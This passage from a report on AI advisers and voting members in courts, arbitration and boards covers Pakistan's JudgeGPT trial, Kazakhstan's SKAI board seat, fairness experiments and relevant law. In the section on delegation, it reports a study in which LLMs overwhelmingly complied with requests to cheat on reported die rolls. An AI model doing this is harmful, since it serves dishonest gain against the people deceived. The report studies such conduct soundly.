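Mehmood and colleagues found no significant increase in frequent AI use among judges who had access but only general training, and concluded that training is probably necessary for lasting adoption. The usage records support this conclusion, but the survey supports it only weakly. With 180 judges in that group, the survey could reliably detect only increases of about 17 points or more, so it could easily have missed one as large as the 13 points found among the trained judges.

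### Whether the courts resolved more cases

The trial's most striking result is that courts with more trained JudgeGPT users resolved more cases. Mehmood and colleagues found this by comparing districts according to the share of their judges who had received JudgeGPT and the targeted training in March 2024. They did not compare the three groups directly because Pakistan's court records count cases by district, not by judge. The available records also ended in December 2024, before the two groups that took the general course started it in February 2025.

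In a district with the median share of treated judges, about one in five, the courts resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%. The result held up in several statistical checks, and districts with high and low shares had followed similar trends before 2024. But the comparison cannot separate the tool's effect from the course's, because every treated judge received both. A district's share of treated judges may also partly reflect how many had volunteered, which was not random.

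The size of the effect is hard to believe. If one judge in five produced the whole increase, each of them must have resolved almost a third more cases than before, or about 36 extra a month, given that the average judge in the trial decided 115. Yet the trained judges sent JudgeGPT only a little over 200 prompts each in the first 40 weeks, or about 23 a month. Each prompt would have had to lead to more than one extra resolved case. The first judges to receive JudgeGPT may have used it more than average, and the course may have improved how they organised their work, but the tool alone probably did not cause an increase this large.

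The same caution applies to the estimate that JudgeGPT saved the courts about $38.50 for every dollar spent on it, because that figure values the extra cases at what it would have cost to hire more judges.

Appeals did not increase. In a district where one judge in five had the tool and training, appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by about 0.15, less than 1% of the average. The decline was not statistically significant under the strictest corrections, so it is safest to assume that the appeal rate did not change. This is some reassurance that the judges were not rushing, but people may accept a bad decision because an appeal costs too much. Reversal rates in higher courts would be more informative and will take years to establish.

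The researchers also had a GPT model compare unlabelled pairs of judgments, one written before the training and one after, by the same judge. It rated the later one better in about 59% of comparisons for trained judges with JudgeGPT and 42% for judges without access. When two Pakistani lawyers made similar comparisons, their combined opinion matched the model's rating 71% of the time, and they agreed with each other 73% of the time. But a GPT model may give higher ratings to prose that a related model helped to write. The judgments also came from coursework, so judges may have submitted their better ones.

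### How much of the judging the judges delegated

Because the researchers ran the platform, they could read the judges' prompts. Nearly 60% asked for information, such as an explanation of a law or procedure. In about a fifth, the judge had already reached a conclusion and wanted help writing, editing or formatting it. In another fifth, the judge delegated some of the substantive work by asking JudgeGPT to assess what the right decision was, supply the reasoning, or write an opinion or order with little input.

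That last figure is a share of prompts, not of judges or cases. A few judges may have delegated constantly while most never did, or nearly all may have done so occasionally. If a fifth of the average trained judge's prompts were of this kind, that judge sent about 40 of them. The prompts also don't show how judges used the answers. One judge might ask for a suggested ruling to test an opinion they had already formed, while another might let the adviser decide the case by copying its suggestion into the judgment.

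Laboratory experiments give some reason to worry about the second judge. In the trial with Pakistani physicians, 20 hours of training on AI did not stop them from following errors researchers had planted in a chatbot's advice. The JudgeGPT course taught judges to check citations and watch for invented cases, and Pakistan's Supreme Court has told judges to verify the tool's references. But nobody planted errors in JudgeGPT's answers, so the JudgeGPT trial cannot show how many mistakes the judges caught. A researcher could find out by sampling prompts in which judges delegated substantive work, having lawyers check JudgeGPT's answers for errors, and seeing whether those errors reached the final judgments.

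### Arbitrators that draft awards

Arbitration gives parties more freedom to choose who decides their dispute, so it is a natural setting for giving a machine a larger role. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue entirely in writing. The system evaluates the claims and drafts an award. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, makes any changes, and signs it.

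Despite its name, the system is therefore an adviser, but its position is unusually strong because the human starts from a complete decision with reasons, much as a judge would after asking JudgeGPT to write an opinion. In the hybrid confirmation tree, by contrast, the second human judges the case without seeing anyone else's answer. An arbitration service could measure how much its reviewers depend on the system's draft by asking some of them to decide the same dispute before reading the draft.

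### A machine with a seat on the board

On 26 September 2025, Kazakhstan's government elected an AI system called SKAI to the board of directors of Samruk-Kazyna, its wholly owned sovereign wealth fund, which has $96 billion in assets. The fund's announcement, *First in the Region* (2025), described SKAI as an independent member "with voting rights". SKAI uses a Kazakh language model and analyses regulations, the board's decisions since 2008 and other documents from the fund's history.

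According to Fergana News, the Hong Kong firm Deep Knowledge Ventures gave an algorithm called VITAL a place on its board in 2014, with a vote on investment decisions. International Holding Company in Abu Dhabi later appointed an AI system called Aiden Insight as a non-voting board observer, which makes it an adviser.

SKAI is formally a voting member of a hybrid panel. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*, part of the fund's annual report for 2025, records that SKAI took part in six of the seven board meetings held between its election and the end of the year. The board decides by simple majority. The report gives each director's attendance but not their votes. No known public record shows how SKAI voted on any question, whether it has ever dissented, or how the board obtains and counts its vote.

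Even a real vote would rarely matter under this rule. For most of the period from September to December 2025, the board had six human members. If all six voted, SKAI could change the result only when they split three to three. After a seventh human joined on 20 December, SKAI could turn a four-to-three majority in favour of a proposal into a tie if all seven voted, but it could not pass a proposal that most of them opposed. SKAI's influence, if it has any, is therefore more likely to come from what it tells the other directors than from its vote.

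The few details about its work fit this. SKAI first attended a meeting in October 2025. The official account from the Kazakh Prime Minister's office, *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), says SKAI presented figures showing that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had risen by 75% in a year, and forecast that purchases would exceed the annual plan. It does not mention a vote by SKAI or anyone else. The office's account of a later meeting, *Olzhas Bektenov chairs Samruk-Kazyna Board of Directors meeting* (2026), published after the July results were in, does not mention SKAI. The human head of the fund's management presented the figures at that meeting.

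The fund's own documents describe SKAI in different ways. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, from its sustainability report, lists SKAI as one of eight directors but names only four independent ones, all human. Samruk-Kazyna's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool* calls SKAI a "platform" that the board has used since September 2025. The fund's statement on its compliance with its own *Code of Corporate Governance* mentions only an AI-based "system" and no new member. The stock exchange seems to have counted SKAI as a person. KASE's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026) put the board at "eight people" in May 2026, and the board had eight members only if SKAI is included.

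How SKAI votes matters because the board usually decides without meeting. In 2025 it held 16 of its 21 meetings by absentee voting, in which directors return written ballots. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, asks who would sign SKAI's ballot and whether its vote would count towards the minimum number needed for a valid decision. Kazakh company law requires directors to be natural persons and does not let them delegate their duties. If an employee reads SKAI's analysis and then marks the ballot, the employee has to decide whether a cautious or mixed answer counts as a yes, so the vote would be partly the employee's.

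The claim that SKAI is independent is also doubtful. The board supervises the fund's management, so an independent director should not depend on that management for information. SKAI runs on a supercomputer owned by Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's companies, and works from documents the fund has given it. The media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko told Fergana News that people will write SKAI's prompts and that the public will never learn the wording. Asking SKAI to list the benefits of a deal will produce a different answer from asking what could go wrong.

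SKAI's reliance on past decisions creates a further risk. On 1 December 2026, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev criticised the fund for bureaucracy, inefficiency, corruption and ineffective boards of directors, as Kemelova (2026) reports in *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna*. A system that learns what a good decision looks like from the board's own records could repeat the habits he wants to end. His remarks are not evidence that SKAI has failed, since the fund has many problems that predate SKAI and nobody outside the fund can tell what SKAI recommended.

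The fund could measure SKAI's contribution without publishing confidential business. It could record SKAI's vote and reasons before the other directors see them, note how each director intended to vote before and after reading them, and publish the number of disagreements each year. For investments, it could later check which votes had been right. The fund plans to have AI support up to 70% of decisions within two years, but that target measures only how often people use the system, so a board could meet it without improving its decisions.

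## Fairness, responsibility and the right to human judges

An accurate panel can lack legitimacy, meaning the right to decide. A private club that tried suspected thieves would have no right to lock them up, even if it never made a mistake. Legitimacy also differs from acceptance, which depends only on whether people are willing to live with the decisions. A properly sworn jury acts legitimately even when it acquits someone most of the public wants in prison, and a biased court can be popular. According to UNC School of Law, the professor who designed the North Carolina mock trial also treated accuracy and legitimacy as separate values.

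Researchers can measure acceptance by asking people how fair a procedure seems. Courts have a practical reason to care about the answers, since people obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair.

### How fair a machine judge seems

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, asked 1,710 Americans to read about a man who loses a case. In one story, he fails to get a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudge on the lens. In the others, a court refuses him bail on a drug charge or gives him the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether the man had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow the reasoning. The algorithm decided alone, and the stories described both kinds of judge as highly competent.

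On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the procedure 0.47 points less fair when an algorithm decided. The gap was about as large for the camera as for the prison sentence. A second experiment, with 5,086 people and only the bail story, found a gap of 0.58 points. In both experiments, a hearing raised the ratings by about 0.3 points on average, and so did reasoning that people could follow. The second experiment's average ratings show the effect of a hearing:

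| | No hearing | Hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Human judge | 4.59 | 4.95 |
| Algorithm | 4.08 | 4.30 |

An algorithm that holds a hearing and reasons clearly seems about as fair as a human judge who does neither. Chen and colleagues call this algorithmic offsetting. Offsetting would help most where human judges have no time for hearings, because a human judge who held hearings would still seem fairer than the algorithm.

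The researchers found no significant evidence that a hearing matters less before a machine than before a human. But in both experiments, a hearing added less for the algorithm than for the human. Roughly combining the two results gives a difference of 0.17 points, on the edge of statistical significance, so people may value a hearing before a machine somewhat less.

The participants' other answers suggest why the gap exists. Doubts about the algorithm's accuracy accounted for about 29% of it in the second experiment, and doubts about its thoroughness for another 27%. Whether John felt he had a voice accounted for only 2%. Chen and colleagues infer that the gap could close as machines prove accurate. That may be too optimistic, because someone who simply dislikes the idea of a machine judge may call it both unfair and inaccurate. Participants had also read in the stories that the algorithm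 was very accurate, and many evidently did not believe it.

These experiments took place in 2020 and 2021, before most people had used a chatbot, and John always lost. A more recent experiment with 4,250 participants had a similar result on explanations. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, found that public decisions seemed fairer when they came with reasons.

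### When a human signs off

Courts are more likely to use a machine as an adviser than to let it decide alone. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues tested this arrangement in two experiments with 7,651 participants, reported in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (2026). Participants rated the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. Human review closed the gap in perceived fairness between human and algorithmic decisions, even when the review was minimal.

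The gap closed completely among white and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals. In an earlier version of the study, the gap between robot and human courts was smaller among Black participants than among white ones, according to a seminar announcement from ACLE (2025), a law and economics centre in Amsterdam. This is a guess, but both results might arise because people with less confidence in human judges lose less when a machine replaces the judge and gain less when the judge returns.

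A smaller experiment supports the main finding. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, told 264 people that a legal decision came from a human, an AI system or both together. Participants rated the AI judge as less fair than the human, but rated the combination about as fair as the human. However, an older study found that human oversight made algorithmic decisions seem fairer, but still less fair than purely human ones, according to the review *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021).

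If the newer results are right, the public may accept human oversight even when the human checks nothing. Suppose a program wrongly recommends jail for ten defendants in every hundred. A judge who glances at each recommendation and signs it will jail all ten, while a judge who studies the files might spare six. The public may see the two judges' courts as about equally fair, so public opinion gives a court little reason to pay for the careful judge. Chen and colleagues call this danger "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed program look legitimate.

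Judges may often disagree with the program and still miss its errors. A court could test their oversight by giving them old cases with planted errors and publishing how many they catch. Because the cases are already closed, the errors they miss would not harm any defendant.

Actual fairness also needs its own test. Daish (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, measured bias in parole decisions by 48 people without legal expertise. They decided alone, with AI advice, and with advice plus a display of possible ethnic bias. With the display, their decisions showed less sex and ethnic bias than when they decided alone, but only marginally less than with the advice by itself. Daish had deliberately balanced the advice, so the experiment shows how fair advice can affect decisions, but a real program's advice may not be fair.

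### Sharing responsibility with a machine

People who share a decision can tell themselves that the outcome was not entirely their doing. In an earlier experiment on dividing money, 26% of people chose a selfish split when they decided alone, compared with 65% when the split needed two people's agreement. *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018) tested whether a computer partner has the same effect as a human one.

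Their experiment had 399 participants, most of them students. In one version, a person deciding alone could take €12 and leave someone else €2, or give both of them €10. In the second, two people decided, and the unequal split went through only if both chose it, much as a conviction may require every juror's vote. In the third, a computer made the second person's choice, which made it a voting member of a small hybrid panel. Participants knew that the computer picked each option as often as people had in an earlier session.

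People felt about 14 points less responsible for the outcome, on a scale from 0 to 100, when they shared the decision with a person than when they decided alone. When they shared it with a computer, the drop was about 16 points, which was not significantly different from the drop with a person. Guilt did not differ significantly between any of the versions. Selfish choices were most common with a human partner and least common alone, but these differences could be due to chance.

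The study found no sign that people behave more selfishly, or feel less guilt, with a machine than with another person. It had only about 60 active deciders in each version, so it could have missed a moderate difference. For a jury, the drop in responsibility from sharing a decision may matter more than whether the partner is a human or a machine. A human juror who shares a verdict with a machine may feel less responsible than a judge sitting alone, but people on an all-human jury would feel the same way.

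Delegating to a machine seems to weaken people's moral restraint more when they can give it vague orders. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid people according to reported die rolls. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. About 75% asked for honest reports when they had to give a machine exact rules, compared with about 15% when they only had to set a dial between accuracy and profit.

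The dial let people profit from cheating without explicitly asking for it. When people wrote instructions in ordinary language, they did not request significantly more cheating from machines than from human agents. But when asked to cheat fully, about half of the human agents refused, while the LLMs overwhelmingly complied. Explicit prohibitions reduced the LLMs' compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

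This experiment was about delegation rather than panels, but someone also has to write the instructions for a machine panel member. If a hospital manager told the machine to "keep recalls at a reasonable level", it might recall fewer patients without the manager ever asking anyone to ignore a suspicious scan, whereas a human radiologist could object to the instruction.

Responsibility may also spread to the people whose decisions train a machine. In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) found that people chose more selfishly when their own decisions had less influence on what an algorithm learned.

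### Who gets the blame

*Rethinking personhood and agency* warns that people may excuse a harmful outcome by saying "the system decided". Whether observers accept this excuse seems to depend on what the machine did.

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) found that people escaped punishment more easily when they delegated a decision to a machine than to another person. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) did not find the same benefit for people who took a machine's advice. In that experiment, 633 Americans could spend up to 20 points to punish people who had kept money instead of giving some of it to a charity.

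Participants spent an average of 5.4 points punishing someone who had acted selfishly without advice, and 4.3 points punishing someone who had done so on an adviser's recommendation. Punishment was the same whether the adviser was a person or an AI system, although participants held people who had followed AI slightly more responsible. They punished people who had ignored advice to be generous most harshly, spending 6.1 points. This harsher punishment for rejecting good advice may help explain why mock jurors were hard on radiologists who overruled a correct machine.

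People may even take on some of a machine's blame. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) told 1,801 people about mistakes by a bank's two-member lending team, without making clear which member was at fault. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants gave the human member 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the other member was an AI system than when it was a person. They did so even when they imagined being the human member. The researchers attribute the difference to a belief that AI has less freedom than a person to act otherwise.

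These were imagined cases, so they are weak evidence of how a real banker would behave under investigation. But they suggest that the people on a hybrid panel could receive more than their share of the blame for a joint mistake. Human members who expected this might check the machine more carefully, or might refuse to serve with it.

### Whether only people may judge people

Even if the public accepted a machine judge and its decisions were accurate, one could still argue that it had no right to judge anyone. A strong version of the argument runs as follows:

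1. Those who judge others should be open to judgment themselves.
2. Someone must own a verdict and answer for it.
3. A judge must be able to show mercy.
4. A jury must be able to acquit against the law when applying it would be unjust.
5. A machine can do none of these things, so it may not judge a person.

The argument leaves open whether every member must have qualities such as mercy or only the panel as a whole. If a machine replaces one of twelve jurors, the other eleven can still show mercy. So if only the panel as a whole needs these qualities, the argument rules out an all-machine jury but not necessarily a hybrid one.

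It is hard to give a machine a vote on a jury but never the deciding vote, because a vote matters only when it decides the verdict. Under Scotland's new rule, which requires ten votes to convict, nine human jurors and a machine could convict a defendant whom the nine could not have convicted alone. A court could prevent this by requiring enough human votes to convict without the machine's.

**Shared vulnerability.** Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's idea of reversible roles supports the first premise. A juror who could one day be the defendant has a reason to judge as she would want others to judge her. But the roles are often reversible only in theory. Adults try teenagers, and a rich juror may try someone for stealing food. The premise is a poor reason to exclude a machine that only advises, since courts already accept readings from breath-testing machines that nobody can put on trial. It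 is a better objection to a machine whose vote can send someone to prison. If a conviction also requires every human juror's vote, nobody goes to prison without the agreement of people who could be defendants themselves.

**Answerability.** In *The Algorithm and the Tribunal*, Meliniotis (2026) defends the second premise in detail for construction disputes in England. He argues that the state should enforce a decision only if a person can claim it as their own judgment and answer for it. A machine can write reasons but does not believe them, and blaming its developer does not make the developer the judge.

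One objection is that human judges are not very answerable either. Jurors give no reasons, and the judges in the war crimes experiment never mentioned the sympathy that seems to have influenced them. Meliniotis replies that a person can still disclose conflicts of interest, face criticism and behave differently next time. Meliniotis adds that human biases vary from person to person, while a single program could bring the same hidden bias to thousands of cases. This second point is an argument against using one program everywhere rather than against machines in general, although LLMs from different companies share many errors.

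Another objection is that the source of a decision should not matter if a machine would decide the same way as a competent person. This objection is most persuasive for routine matters. Meliniotis describes an English online service for money claims in which an algorithm sets the instalments when someone admits a debt but needs time to pay. Either party can then ask a judge to reconsider. A right to a human judge could similarly be a right of appeal instead of a guarantee that a person decides first, but it would protect only people who knew they could appeal and had the time to do so.

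Answerability is a bigger problem for machines that advise than one might expect. Meliniotis considers hybrid decisions the greatest threat, because a machine that summarises the parties' cases has already affected which facts look important. An adjudicator who comes to rely on such summaries becomes the decision's editor rather than its author, and perhaps only its publisher. The machine's influence on a signed judgment may be hidden, whereas a recorded vote is visible, so someone who cares about answerability could reasonably prefer giving a machine a limited vote to letting it advise without limit.

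**Mercy.** A program can impose lighter sentences, and some LLMs did favour the sympathetic defendant in the war crimes appeal. Defenders of the third premise would call this leniency, not mercy. In their view, a merciful judge recognises that a punishment is deserved and chooses to impose less, while a program that cuts sentences for remorse is applying another rule. But human judges do not show mercy equally, as the longer sentences for Black offenders in Virginia suggest, and some defendants might prefer a predictable reduction to a judge's compassion. Mercy also mainly concerns the punishment, so this premise is a stronger reason to keep machines from controlling a sentence than to keep them from voting on who fired a gun.

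A jury can acquit a defendant even when the evidence proves guilt, which lawyers call nullification. Some northern juries in the United States used this power before the Civil War to protect people who had helped slaves escape. All-white southern juries later used it to free white men who had killed Black people. The power can therefore check unjust laws or cause injustice, depending on who sits on the jury.

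A designer could instruct a machine to consider nullification. But nullification is meant to protect citizens from the state, and the state would probably choose the machine and approve its instructions. The LLMs in Katz and Zamir's experiments followed such instructions closely, which makes this worry more concrete. Winter, who examines how machine judging could strain liberal democracy, includes judicial independence among the principles at risk.

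Nullification is also the strongest objection to giving a machine even one vote in twelve. On a jury that must be unanimous to acquit as well as to convict, a machine that always applied the law could prevent the other eleven jurors from acquitting against the law, causing a deadlock and perhaps a second trial. Letting the machine block convictions but not acquittals would solve this problem. A machine that advised the jury but had no vote could not block an acquittal either, though its advice might persuade the jurors not to acquit.

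Together, the premises make a good case against a machine that convicts or sentences alone. The case is weaker against a machine that can only prevent a conviction, although such a machine could still free guilty people. The premises do not rule out advice from a machine, but they give a reason for the human members to form their own opinions before hearing it.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk, but does not ban it, when judicial authorities use it to help research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. Similar tools for arbitration and other private dispute resolution can also fall into this category. According to the Act's introductory text, the final decision must remain a human activity, but this text guides interpretation of the law and does not itself impose a duty.

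Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Skitka's training experiment showed that such awareness is a modest safeguard. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so it does not directly prevent human-washing.

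It is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. In most cases, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This could provide some of the independence that the two-person cockpit crews lacked, if each person examines the evidence and not just the machine's answer.

Courts do not have to comply with these rules yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amendment postponed them. Article 14 will apply to AI used in courts from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products that EU safety law already covers from 2 August 2028.

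European data protection law restricts some decisions that machines make alone. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score can itself count as such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A decision may therefore count as automated even if a human signs off on it. In the United States, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score at sentencing in *State v. Loomis* (2016), but held that the score must not determine the sentence.

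Rules about who may hold an office are a firmer barrier to giving a machine a vote. Jury laws in the United States and England exclude machines through their eligibility requirements, without having to mention them. Jurors in American federal courts must be citizens aged at least 18 who have lived in the district for a year. England's Juries Act also sets age and residence requirements.

France requires arbitrators in domestic cases to be natural persons, meaning human beings. England's Arbitration Act 1996 has no such explicit rule, but it makes an arbitrator's authority personal and ends it when the arbitrator dies. Meliniotis thinks attempts to enforce a fully automated decision in England would probably fail. The American Arbitration Association avoids this problem, at least formally, by having a human arbitrator sign its drafts.

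Company law varies more. Delaware and Kazakhstan both require every company director to be a natural person, and the Kazakh rule casts doubt on SKAI's seat. A British company needs only one human director and can have another company as a second, but a program cannot be a director because it is not a legal person. The Companies Act 2006 also requires British directors to exercise independent judgment, so a human director who always voted as a program recommended could breach that duty.
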